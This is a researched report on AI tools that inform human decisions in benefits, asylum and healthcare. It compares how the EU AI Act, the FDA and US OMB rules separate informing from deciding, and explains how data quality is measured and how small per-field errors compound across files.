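# AI Information Tools in Human Decisions: Accuracy, Data Quality and Appropriate Use

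## What an AI information tool is

An AI information tool is a computer system that supplies data, analysis or advice to a person, who then makes a decision. Doctors, judges, police officers, bank staff and benefit caseworkers all use such tools. The tool may find a document, summarise a file, estimate a probability or raise an alarm, but only the decision maker, the person with the authority and duty to decide the case, grants a benefit or orders an arrest. Usually one organisation, the provider, develops the tool and puts it on the market, and another, the deployer, such as a hospital or a ministry, uses it.

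Much of the research literature calls this arrangement decision support. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) defines decision support as any interaction in which a person uses AI output as input to a decision. This definition includes a self-driving car whose driver stays alert for failures. The term "information tool" is narrower. It excludes such a car, which steers itself, because an information tool takes no action on the case.

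### Four functions a machine can take over

Human factors, the study of how people work with machines, offers a useful way to classify these tools. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work that automation can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. At a benefits agency, for example, someone gathers the medical reports and pay records, works out what they imply about the claimant's health and income, picks an outcome, and issues the payment or the refusal letter. An organisation can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The agency might let software issue every payment while staff still read every form.

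Information tools belong to acquisition and analysis.

Other scales measure how much say a person keeps once a system has produced an output. The OECD's (2024) framework for classifying AI systems uses four levels. At the lowest, "no-action autonomy", the system cannot act on its output, which the human can use or disregard. At the next three levels, respectively, the system acts if a human agrees, acts unless a human vetoes, and acts with no human involvement. *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance* (Van Rooy, 2024) uses a five-level scale whose lowest level is a machine that offers options, such as a satellite navigation system proposing routes. These scales are good at separating tools from systems that act, but less good at telling tools apart. A program that finds a document and one that recommends refusing a claim can both fall at the lowest level, whereas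 the four-function model separates them.

### The main kinds

Search tools find material for the decision maker. The US Social Security Administration, which runs federal disability benefits, has one called IMAGEN. According to ACT-IAC's *Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation (IMAGEN)*, the software analyses the clinical text in applicants' health records so that adjudicators can more easily find content relevant to a claim.

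Summary tools condense material that the decision maker already has. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. The tool uses a large language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to generate text). The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives the results of a pilot of the tool.

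A score is a number or category that indicates how likely an outcome is, such as disease, loan default or reoffending. Developers typically fit a model to past cases with known outcomes, and the model applies the patterns found in those cases to new ones. The OECD gives the example of a credit-scoring system that combines human-written rules with loan repayment data to help a bank judge an applicant.

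An alert interrupts the person using the tool. Buijsman and colleagues cite the Epic system, which hospitals use to detect the risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and prompt clinicians to act. Often an alert is just a score with a cut-off, and the message appears only when the score is above it.

The newest kind is the written answer from a language model. In the Home Office's second tool, Asylum Policy Search, the caseworker uses a chat interface to ask about conditions in a claimant's country, and the tool finds and summarises the relevant policy notes. The designers require the caseworker to then read the full note. According to *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), the search tool went out in July 2025 to every caseworker who decides claims, and the summary tool followed in April 2026.

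According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, a British immigration law information service, Asylum Policy Search and the other asylum tool both create new text for the decision maker rather than only indexing or organising existing sources. When a tool paraphrases a page instead of pointing the caseworker to it, the paraphrase replaces some of the caseworker's own reading and may misstate the source.

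### Where information shades into decision

A recommendation names an outcome, so it leans towards selecting a decision. A score seems to do this less. "The chance of an overpayment on this claim is 30%" is a statement about the world, and later events can show whether such statements are accurate on average. Choosing an action based on that number also requires weighing the possible consequences.

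Let *p* be the probability of an overpayment, *M* the harm of missing one and *R* the harm of a needless review, and assume for simplicity that a review always finds the overpayment. A review is then worthwhile when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *R*, which is the same as *p* > *R* / (*R* + *M*).

An agency that counts a missed overpayment as four times as bad as a needless review should review every claim above 20%, while one that counts them as equally bad should start at 50%. The first agency would review the claim at 30% and the second would not, even though they agree on the facts. So when a screen shows "high risk" instead of the number, whoever set the cut-off has already made part of the decision, perhaps without the caseworker knowing it.

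The OECD's framework shows how hard the border is to draw. It describes a credit score as a recommendation on whether to grant a loan. In a 2021 OECD survey that invited people to classify this and other systems, no answer on the credit-scoring system's level of autonomy received more than half the responses.

Whether a tool informs a decision or makes it also depends on which decision one has in mind. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that identifies claims for review in Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit, and says that staff will make all decisions. A month earlier, the department said in a written answer, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. The statements are compatible, since these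 reviews check whether a claim is accurate and are not in themselves fraud investigations. The model only informs the decision about whether a claimant keeps the money, but it comes close to deciding who has to go through a review.

### A caseworker with three tools

A caseworker, for example, might have to decide a disability benefit claim from someone with a back injury. The claimant's file has 140 pages of medical reports, letters and pay records. The caseworker has three tools. One finds the relevant rules in the agency's rulebook, one summarises the file in two pages, and one scores the likelihood of an overpayment, which is a payment above what the rules allow.

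The case is invented, but agencies have good reason to want such tools. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025) explains that the Social Security Administration processes millions of disability claims a year through a complex, multi-step procedure. *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*, a page from the US government's Technology Modernization Fund, gives increasingly complex medical records and limited staff as the reasons for improving IMAGEN.

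An error can reach the caseworker's decision in three ways.

A tool can work as its developers intended and still give a wrong result because its data are wrong. If the file contains the pay record of another person with the same name, the scoring model may produce a high likelihood of overpayment because that record shows the claimant earning too much. If the rulebook lacks last month's amendment, the search tool may bring up a rule that no longer applies. In both cases, nothing on the screen looks odd. Deployers may not know how good their data are. In the OECD's completed classification of the credit-scoring system, the entry for data quality includes the words "quality unknown".

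The tool may also process good data wrongly. A summary might omit the medical report's finding that the claimant cannot sit for more than twenty minutes. In the Home Office pilot, specialists judged 9% of the asylum summaries to be inaccurate or missing information. Illingworth reports that 45 of 203 summaries, or about 22%, failed a later check. The Home Office has not published its marking form, so the two rates may not measure quite the same thing. Buijsman and colleagues point out that AI systems become less reliable on inputs unlike their training data, so a scoring model trained on salaried employees might do badly on a claimant with irregular freelance income.

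Finally, the caseworker may misuse a sound output. A 30% chance of overpayment means that about seven in ten such claims involve no overpayment. A caseworker who takes the score as proof of dishonesty, and so doubts the account of the back injury, makes a mistake that no improvement in the data or the model would prevent. Ignoring a correct summary in favour of a hasty first impression is also misuse.

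One of these errors can cause another. If the scoring model uses the summary as an input, a sentence dropped from the summary can produce a wrong score. The OECD warns that errors can propagate and multiply when developers combine models. Distinguishing the causes is still useful because they need different fixes; correcting a pay record, for example, does not stop a model from dropping sentences.

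### Why a human decision does not remove the risk

Officials often respond to concerns about such tools by saying that a person makes the final decision. In April 2026 an MP asked what the Home Office was doing to keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries away from caseworkers. Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) records that the minister, Alex Norris, began his reply with the principle of a "human in the loop", saying that decision makers cannot use the tool to decide a claim and that it is only an aid. He is right about who has the authority to decide, but this does not establish whether that person will notice a mistake.

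Omissions are the hardest errors to notice because nothing on the page shows that something is missing. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a paper from the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, argues that omissions from asylum summaries may affect outcomes in ways that are neither transparent nor predictable. Claimants are badly placed to catch them. Illingworth notes that asylum seekers may correct the record of their interview but may not see the summary.

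Buijsman and colleagues offer the more general explanation that AI systems mostly lack failure signals. A radiologist who sees that a patient has stopped holding their breath during an MRI scan knows the image will suffer and pauses the scan. Pilots train on warning lights and the protocol for each. Users of AI systems seldom have anything comparable. The output looks the same whether the system is working well or is far outside the range of cases it can handle. Confidence ratings do not solve this, because they can be high even when the output is wildly wrong. Users have a general idea of how reliable the tool is but little means of telling which cases it gets wrong, so some follow it when it is wrong and others ignore it when it is right.

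Checking takes time, which gives users a reason to do less of it. In the Home Office pilot, decision makers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a 32% reduction. A caseworker who compared every line of the summary with the transcript would presumably lose most of that time saving. Some users reported saving little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from.

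The same pilot also provides the best evidence on the other side. Its first round had 60 decision makers with the tool and 15 without, and its second had 45 and 15. When reviewers checked a sample of the decisions, a similar proportion passed in both groups, and no interviewee felt that the summary had influenced a decision. This is mildly reassuring, but specialists had already read every summary and removed the 9% that were faulty. The decision makers never saw those summaries, so we don't know how many of the errors they would have caught. Interviewees also could not report influence they did not notice.

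People also make errors of their own. Van Rooy observes that even when a machine only offers options, a decision maker may favor the first one listed or the one that fits an existing belief. People can also lose skills as they use these tools. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which financial professionals reported that, as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers' data and about how to do the tasks unaided. A caseworker who has read only summaries for three years may be worse at catching their errors than one who started last month.

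### Why the rules are usually lighter

Lawmakers nonetheless tend to regulate tools that inform decisions less strictly than systems that act on their own. The EU's AI Act, for example, makes allowances for some preparatory tasks, such as indexing a file. There is a reasonable case for this. A wrong summary harms nobody until someone relies on it, and it may be corrected before then. A system that stops payments by itself can repeat one mistake across thousands of claims before anyone checks. With an information tool, a named official can also explain the decision, and a tribunal can overrule that official. Strict rules for all software that informs decisions would also cover search engines and spreadsheets.

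Human factors research gives this some support. Parasuraman and colleagues argue that how far to automate should depend partly on the automation's reliability and the consequences of the resulting decisions and actions. Experiments have also found that the more of a task automation performs, the worse people tend to cope when it fails. The OECD says that systems that act without human involvement raise important policy questions, especially in critical functions or where human rights are at risk.

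This argument rests mostly on the person being able to check the output and being free to reject it. "Uses or disregards at will" describes the caseworker's formal position, but with a 140-page file and a queue of other claims, disregarding the two-page summary takes much more time than using it. The stakes for the person affected by the decision are not necessarily lower either. In the OECD's credit-scoring example, the user is a bank employee whom the framework classes as an "amateur", and people cannot opt out of the system.

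## Where regulators draw the line between informing and deciding

To exempt tools that only inform, regulators use different tests to separate them from tools that decide, so a tool can pass one test and fail another. Under the EU's AI Act, the result depends mostly on the task the provider intended the tool to do. Under US law on medical software, it depends on whether a doctor can check the reasons for a recommendation. US federal agencies must consider how much weight the output carries in the decision.

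### The EU's list and the way off it

The AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including for the quality of their data and the accuracy of their output. Many information tools are high-risk under Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas such as employment, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services. A benefits agency's tools fall under point 5(a), which covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate a person's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

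Article 6(3) lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk class if the system meets at least one of four conditions and does not profile people. The reasoning is that such a system typically does not materially influence the outcome of a decision and so poses no significant risk of harm.

The scope of this exemption is not yet settled. The main guide is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July. Borak (2026), in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, reports complaints from business groups that the draft could classify too many systems as high-risk. According to Secure Privacy's *EU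 AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's blog post, the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. No final version appears to have come out by early December.

### Why a human in the loop does not settle it

Having a person make the final decision does little to keep a system out of the AI Act's high-risk class. According to the European Commission, a system falls under Annex III if its intended purpose includes a use listed there, and human involvement cannot change that purpose. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight can hardly also exempt them. The degree of human involvement can matter when deciding whether a listed system is exempt, but only as evidence that the system's task is narrow or preparatory, or that it only improves finished work.

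The intended purpose is the use the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, and the European Commission expects these to agree. If the terms of service rule out benefit decisions but the brochure shows a caseworker deciding a claim, the disclaimer does not keep the system from counting as high-risk. A general-purpose chatbot can also count as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude the listed high-risk uses. A deployer that changes the intended purpose, such as an agency that uses an ordinary chatbot to assess claims, may take on a provider's duties.

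The provider has to make this judgement before the tool goes on the market, so the test concerns the planned use rather than what caseworkers later do with the tool. The Act calls predictable departures from the instructions "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and defines them as outside the intended purpose.

### The four conditions

Meeting one condition is enough to qualify for the exemption, and providers cannot add conditions of their own. The European Commission says the conditions must be interpreted narrowly because the exemption departs from rules that protect fundamental rights.

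A *narrow procedural task* changes the form or arrangement of information without judging it. An immigration authority could use an exempt tool to scan visa files, convert them to searchable text, sort them into fixed folders such as "identity documents" and mark exact duplicates. The tool would lose the exemption if it hid documents, ranked them by merit or labelled some as less useful, because the officer would then receive evidence already assessed for usefulness.

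The exemption also covers tools that *improve the result of a previously completed human activity*. Once someone has finished the work and reached a result, the tool may refine it, for example by polishing a draft or linking its conclusions to the evidence. A tool that checks an official's decision and produces a substantially different one does not count as improving it. The improvement also must not change the rights or economic position of the person affected. This is a little puzzling, because the Commission's examples include tools that flag errors or contradictions in finished work, and such flags are sometimes useful because they lead the official to change the outcome. Presumably the tool stays exempt because the official makes the change.

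A tool may *detect decision-making patterns or deviations from them*, as when software finds that a teacher's grading has become inconsistent. This condition allows the most substantive role, since the tool's findings can lead a person to replace the earlier assessment. The tool may be used only after a person has completed the assessment. It may compare that assessment with earlier decisions but may not extract criteria from them and propose a new outcome. Before anything changes, a person must properly review the case, including what the original decision maker considered. A benefits agency could use such a tool to check the quality of last year's eligibility decisions, but not to suggest outcomes on live claims.

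For most search tools, the relevant condition will be the one for a *preparatory task*, meaning work done before the assessment begins. The Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble) give indexing, searching, processing and linking as examples, and specify that the possible impact on the later assessment must be very low. General reference material can qualify, but a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case cannot, because the Commission considers its role decisive. "Decisive" is a strong word for advice that the official may reject, but an advantage of the rule is that nobody has to measure how often officials reject such advice.

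### Profiling and linked systems

A tool that profiles people stays high-risk even if it meets one of the conditions. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Predicting or concluding something about people is usually profiling, but sorting them by age or sex is not necessarily. The European Commission gives the example of a customs tool that uses information about traders to find suspect shipments, which is not profiling because the tool assesses goods. A tool that looks for odd recruitment decisions by evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics does profile, so it cannot rely on the condition on patterns, which it would otherwise meet.

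Most scores about individuals predict something personal, so this rule keeps nearly all scoring tools on the Annex III list in the high-risk class, even when they play only a small part in the decision.

Providers also cannot keep an exemption by splitting a system into parts. If several AI systems work together and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, the Commission would classify them as one system, and a module that would be exempt alone would lose its exemption. The same applies to AI agents that coordinate their actions towards a high-risk purpose. A preparatory component keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed or structure outputs that materially influence the examination of a case.

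### What exempt providers still have to do

The provider decides whether the exemption applies. Before putting the tool on the market, it must write down the tool's intended purpose, why the tool is on the Annex III list, which condition it meets and why, and why it does not profile anyone. National market surveillance authorities can ask for this assessment at any time. The provider must also register the tool in an EU database, which the European Commission encourages organisations to check when buying a tool. If an authority finds that a tool was wrongly classified, it can require the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and it can impose penalties if the provider misclassified the tool to avoid those rules.

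The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, calls the registration of exempt tools crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but removes two items from the registration form. These are the list of member states where the tool is available and the short summary of the grounds for considering it not high-risk. The database will still show which condition the provider relies on. A claimant's lawyer will not find the provider's reasons for thinking the condition applies there, although the authorities can still obtain them.

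### When the EU rules start

The Digital Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines and that only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, had appeared by that month.

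If a high-risk system is on the market before the rules start, they apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits agency that installs a scoring tool in the summer of 2027 could therefore run it for about three years before the high-risk requirements apply.

### The caseworker's tools under the EU test

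The caseworker's rulebook search, file summary and overpayment score are all used to help decide a claim for a public benefit, and the European Commission counts invalidity benefits among the essential ones. Each tool therefore falls under Annex III unless it qualifies for an exemption.

The overpayment score cannot qualify for an exemption under any of the conditions, because it uses personal data to predict something about the claimant's finances or conduct, which is profiling. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud or irregularities. Such software is high-risk even though a human case handler then takes over, because the flag exposes the applicant to further scrutiny, delay or refusal. By this reasoning, the model that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing to pick Universal Credit claims for review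 would also be high-risk if the Act applied in Britain, even with the department's assurance that staff make all the decisions.

The rulebook search is probably exempt. The Commission describes a tool that points an official to the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines for a benefits decision, and treats this as preparatory because the tool does not analyse the case. But the exemption depends on the tool staying general. In another example, a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about an individual application is high-risk, even though the handler remains responsible for the decision. A chatbot that only looks up facts in the application, such as the applicant's age, is exempt. With a chat interface, a caseworker can move from an exempt use to a high-risk one by adding a sentence about the claimant to a legal question. A provider that wants the exemption would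 have to design the tool not to answer legal questions about individual cases, and describe it that way.

The two-page summary is the uncertain case. The draft exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for decisions on healthcare benefits, because the tool only summarises and the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But much of the appeal of a two-page summary is that the caseworker can read less of the file. If the agency means its staff to rely on the summary alone, the draft's example no longer covers the tool.

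The example also fits badly with other parts of the draft. To reduce 140 pages to two, a tool has to select what matters, and the Commission says elsewhere that labelling material as useful or less useful is a value judgement that goes beyond a narrow procedural task. It also says that requiring human involvement is not enough to qualify for the exemption, yet the exemption in this example rests largely on the handler's review. A provider could answer that a summary, unlike a score, does not assess the claim. That is plausible if the summary goes through the reports one by one, but less so if it sets out the evidence for and against the claimant being unfit for work. In a related example, software summarises a conversation between a case handler and an applicant, and the exemption depends on the handler having been present and able to check the result. The caseworker with the file has no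 comparable memory to check the summary against.

If the agency fed the summary into the scoring model, the two would clearly count as one system, and the summary would be high-risk along with the score.

### US medical software: can the doctor check it?

In the United States, software for diagnosing or treating disease can be a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates and may have to clear or approve before sale. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device, in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA explains how it reads this section in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January 2026. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) is a transcript of that guidance. Software must meet all four of the section's criteria to be excluded, whereas the EU does not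 require all of its conditions to be met.

Under Criterion 1, the software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test on a sample, or a pattern from a device that measures the body. A single laboratory glucose result is acceptable, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern, so it is not. The software may use a radiologist's written findings but not the scan itself.

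Under Criterion 2, the software must display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or general, such as clinical guidelines. The FDA expects general information to come from sources like peer-reviewed studies, or to be "independently verified and validated as accurate, reliable, not omitting material information".

Criterion 3 requires that the software support or provide recommendations to a health care professional. The FDA takes this to mean that the software may inform or influence the professional's judgement but not replace or direct it. Software for patients does not meet this criterion. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Covington, notes that the new guidance does not address patient-facing tools.

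Criterion 4 comes closest to defining "informing". It requires the software to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating a patient.

The main change in 2026 concerns software that gives a single answer. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA said that software failed Criterion 3 if it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment rather than a list of options. The agency still interprets the law this way, but according to the text that Innolitics transcribes, it does not intend to enforce the device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. For example, a program may now name one antibiotic for a patient based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, or estimate the risk of future heart trouble from weight,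 smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test.

Small changes would bring these programs back under the FDA's oversight. For the antibiotic tool, it would be enough to also analyse spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection. For the heart tool, it would be enough to use genetic data with no established relevance or to predict an event within the next 24 hours. The leniency also depends on a medical judgement about whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one, and the National Law Review points out that the FDA has not explained how it will decide this. Two cardiologists may well disagree, and a developer has to guess the answer for every patient the software is used for.

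The 24-hour example shows the FDA's concern with urgent decisions. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* reports the agency's warning that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can make clinicians over-rely on software, especially when time is short. In 2022 the FDA considered urgency under Criterion 3, so software for time-critical decisions did not count as merely supporting a recommendation. According to Covington, the agency now considers urgency under Criterion 4 and says that a professional may be unable to independently review the basis of a recommendation when the decision is time-critical. The National Law Review adds that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is, and that the discussion of Criterion 3 still partly reflects the old position.

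Urgency fits better under Criterion 4 because it affects whether anyone can check a recommendation much more than whether the software is offering one. A sepsis alert may list every reading behind it and still leave a nurse no time to review them. Not much changes in practice, since Covington expects the FDA to keep regulating such software as before. The agency still has not said when a decision becomes "time-critical". The heart tool example suggests that a 24-hour horizon is too short, but developers do not know whether three days would be long enough.

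### US federal agencies: how much does the output weigh?

When federal agencies use AI themselves, they follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The memorandum defines an AI use as "high-impact" when the output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The agency must then take minimum precautions, such as testing the tool before deployment, assessing its impact, monitoring it, training its users and giving affected people a way to appeal.

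This test applies even when a human makes the decision. The wording suits information tools well, because an output can be a basis for a decision only if someone or something else makes the decision. OMB also presumes that certain uses are high-impact, and an agency that disagrees about one of its own uses must document why.

The word "principal" is hard to apply because OMB does not define it. The phrase is "*a* principal basis", so a decision can presumably have several. An overpayment score that triggers a review is very likely a principal basis for starting the review, but not necessarily for the caseworker's conclusion. For IMAGEN, the Social Security Administration's tool for finding relevant passages in medical records, the answer depends largely on how the adjudicator uses it. An adjudicator who uses it to find the right page and then reads the surrounding pages is relying on the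 record. If the adjudicator reads only the passages the tool finds, its selection starts to look like a principal basis for the decision.

### Comparing the tests

The tests can give different answers for the file summary. Under the EU test, the answer depends largely on whether the provider wrote that caseworkers were meant to go back to the reports, and whether its brochure is consistent with that. A test like the FDA's would depend on the summary's design. Linking every sentence to a page in the file lets the caseworker check the summary, but checking is slow without references, as some users in the Home Office's asylum pilot complained. OMB's test depends on how far the decision rests on the summary, so neither the brochure nor the links would settle it.

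Of these, the weight of the output is closest to what matters to the claimant, but it is also the hardest to establish. It varies between caseworkers, and probably with their workload, and an agency cannot know it before the tool is in use. Intended purpose is easier to establish because an authority can judge it from documents before anyone comes to harm. The provider also knows in advance which rules to follow. However, the documents may describe caseworkers as more careful than they are in practice.

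The ability to check falls somewhere between them. An inspector can examine it in the product, and it concerns something that safety depends on. But a doctor who can review the basis for a recommendation may not do so. The FDA addresses part of this problem by considering time pressure, and the AI Act's exemption has no equivalent. The Commission's condition that the case handler review the reports does not account for how many claims are waiting.

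The EU and US regimes also disagree about recommendations. Naming one antibiotic for one patient is about as specific as a recommendation can be. By the logic of Article 6(3), it could never be preparatory, but the FDA would not intervene if the doctor can see the reasons and no other drug is appropriate. (This compares only the principles, since medical software in the EU mostly comes under the rules for regulated products.) The EU approach assumes that a recommendation steers the person who receives it, while the US approach assumes that a professional who can see the reasons will think for themselves. Only evidence about how people behave can show which assumption is closer to the truth.

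### Can an exempt tool shape decisions without a duty of accuracy?

If a tool is exempt under Article 6(3), its provider and deployer do not have to meet the Act's high-risk obligations, including the accuracy requirement. The provider also does not have to show separately that the tool is harmless. The European Commission accepts that a tool that meets one of the exemption's conditions might still carry certain risks, but says that there is no independent assessment of harm beyond those conditions.

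This objection is serious for summaries. A summary that omits the finding about how long the claimant can sit contains no recommendation or evaluation. But if the caseworker does not go back to the medical report, the omission may still decide the claim, more surely than a risk score that the caseworker reads with some suspicion. If an exempt tool had an error rate like that of the Home Office's asylum summaries, the AI Act would not require its provider to measure or reduce that rate.

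Some duties still apply, so the objection goes too far if it means that none do. EU data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, and a benefits agency must still base its decisions on the evidence. An authority can also reopen the provider's classification. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. But these duties mostly concern the agency's records and decisions, or the provider's choice of category, and they do not require anyone to test how often the summarising software omits a material fact.

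The European Commission justifies the exemption as proportionate because it fits the regulatory burden to the case, and presents the closed list in Annex III as a way to spare most systems in the listed areas. The full set of high-risk duties would be excessive for a program that finds duplicate pages. If the duties also covered every search tool, some agencies would keep their old keyword search or have no tool at all, which would not help claimants. People also miss things in 140-page files, and a tired caseworker might well make fewer errors with an unregulated summary of decent quality to read alongside the reports than without one.

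This reply is convincing for tools whose mistakes are easy to see. If the program wrongly marks two pages as duplicates, the caseworker can look at both. The reply is much weaker for summaries, where the claim of very low impact depends on the caseworker reading the reports. The provider only has to intend for the caseworker to read them, and no one has to check whether that happens.

Lawmakers could also have chosen something between the full regime and almost no requirements. The FDA's reading of Criterion 2 attaches a condition about accuracy and material omissions to an exemption, though the condition covers only the reference information that the software uses. The EU could ask the provider of an exempt summary tool to test it on a sample of real files and publish the rate of serious omissions. That would cost far less than full compliance and give an agency useful information before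 it buys the tool. The 2026 amendments instead reduced disclosure by removing the provider's reasons from the database.

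## The quality of the data that goes in

Testing a summary tool on real files would show how often it drops a material fact, but not whether the files themselves were accurate. Developers build a tool on one body of data, often thousands of past cases, and the tool then reads other data about the case at hand. The EU's AI Act defines these two kinds of data separately, in the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Developers use training data to fit the system's parameters, validation data to evaluate and tune it, and testing data to check it independently before it goes on the market. The system then uses input data to produce an output.

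A fault in the training data can affect a whole group of people. If the caseworker's overpayment model was trained only on salaried employees, it may score every freelancer wrongly, even if every freelancer's file is correct. People can find this fault only by comparing results across many claims. A fault in the input data usually harms one person, such as a claimant whose file contains a namesake's pay record. That claimant could spot the error at a glance, and correcting the record would correct the score. Shared reference material falls between the two, since a rulebook that lacks last month's amendment can mislead every caseworker who searches it.

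### Five dimensions of data quality

Data quality means fitness for a particular use. An address list may be good enough for planning bus routes but far too old to use for stopping someone's benefit payments. The main international reference on data quality for AI is the ISO/IEC 5259 series of standards. Part 2, on measurement, appeared in 2024, and the European standards bodies adopted it unchanged as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

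Most of its measures are ratios. Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, give the general form as

*X* = *A* / *B*,

where *B* is the number of items to which a requirement applies and *A* is the number that meet it. If 950 of 1,000 pay entries contain an amount, their completeness is 0.95.

Accuracy is the degree to which data represent the true value of what they describe. *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (2025) divides it into syntactic accuracy (whether a value has a valid form) and semantic accuracy (whether it is true). If a person's record lists a monthly wage of £2,100 that somebody else earned, the entry is syntactically accurate but semantically inaccurate. To measure semantic accuracy, an agency has to compare entries, usually a sample of them, with a source it trusts. If it checks 200 wages with employers and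 finds four wrong, it estimates an error rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 5%.

Completeness is the share of expected values that are present. An agency can measure it by cell or by record. The figure by record is usually lower, because one missing value makes the whole record incomplete.

Currency, which the standard calls "currentness", means that data are of the right age for their use. Someone has to decide what that age is, because a pay record may be out of date within a month while a date of birth never is. US officials use a federal tool called SAVE to look for noncitizens on voter rolls. According to PolitiFact, it draws on Social Security data that can be out of date for naturalised citizens, because the agency has historically relied on people to report the change in person. In Boone County, Missouri, more than half of the voters whom SAVE identified as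 noncitizens were citizens, according to the Texas Tribune. The Washington Times (2026) reports an official accuracy rate of 98% for SAVE, but that figure measures how often staff verified records correctly in manual reviews, not how current the records are.

Representativeness is how well the data reflect the people or situations the tool will be used for. Jung and colleagues say software cannot measure it alone, because an expert has to judge which characteristics matter. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes rules that the EU's aviation safety agency is preparing, under which developers would use statistical goodness-of-fit tests to compare their data with the conditions prescribed for the system. The paper applies these tests to one parameter at a time. A benefits agency could test its data on claimants' ages and types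 of work in the same way, but the data might match the claimant population on each and still include hardly any older freelancers.

Traceability is the degree to which data carry an audit trail of who accessed them and what changed. An agency can measure it as the share of records with a known source and history. A traceable record may still be wrong, but staff can find out where an error, such as the namesake's pay record, came from and which other files received it.

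### What the measures catch

The standards omit many of the details needed to apply their measures. For example, the formula for syntactic accuracy uses a count of syntactically accurate values but doesn't specify how to identify them. Jung and colleagues say organisations hardly use these measures because of such gaps. They wrote software that fills the gaps for 20 of the measures, mostly by learning what normal values look like from a clean dataset.

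To test the software, they deliberately corrupted part of a 1,000-row benchmark table about hospitals. In one test, they replaced half the values in the affected columns with other values from the same column, roughly what happens when someone else's details end up in a file. The syntactic accuracy score fell by only 0.004. In another, they divided numbers by 100, as if someone had confused pounds with pence, and the check for values outside the normal range did not detect the change.

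Checks that used the rest of the row did far better. A measure of whether columns agreed with each other, as a postcode should with its town, fell by 0.89 on the swapped values. When a language model judged each value in the context of its row, the score fell by 0.57. These results are encouraging, but the errors were artificial and mostly random, and the method needs clean reference data, which an agency that doubts its records may not have.

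### How small errors add up

A low error rate per field can still mean that many files contain a mistake. Suppose the overpayment model reads 20 fields and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the share of files with at least one error is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%.

The agency could truthfully report that 99% of its entries are accurate. If each file had 100 fields, 63% of files would contain at least one error. To reduce the share of 20-field files with an error to 1%, the agency would have to cut the error rate per field to about 0.05%.

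Real errors often come in groups, because one misfiled record can make many fields wrong at once. If all 20 fields were always right or wrong together, only 1% of files would contain an error, but every field in those files would be wrong. The hospital table is fairly close to the independent case. Before Jung and colleagues corrupted it, 98.7% of its cells had a value and 83.3% of its rows had no gaps. If gaps occurred independently across its 17 columns, about 80% of rows would have none.

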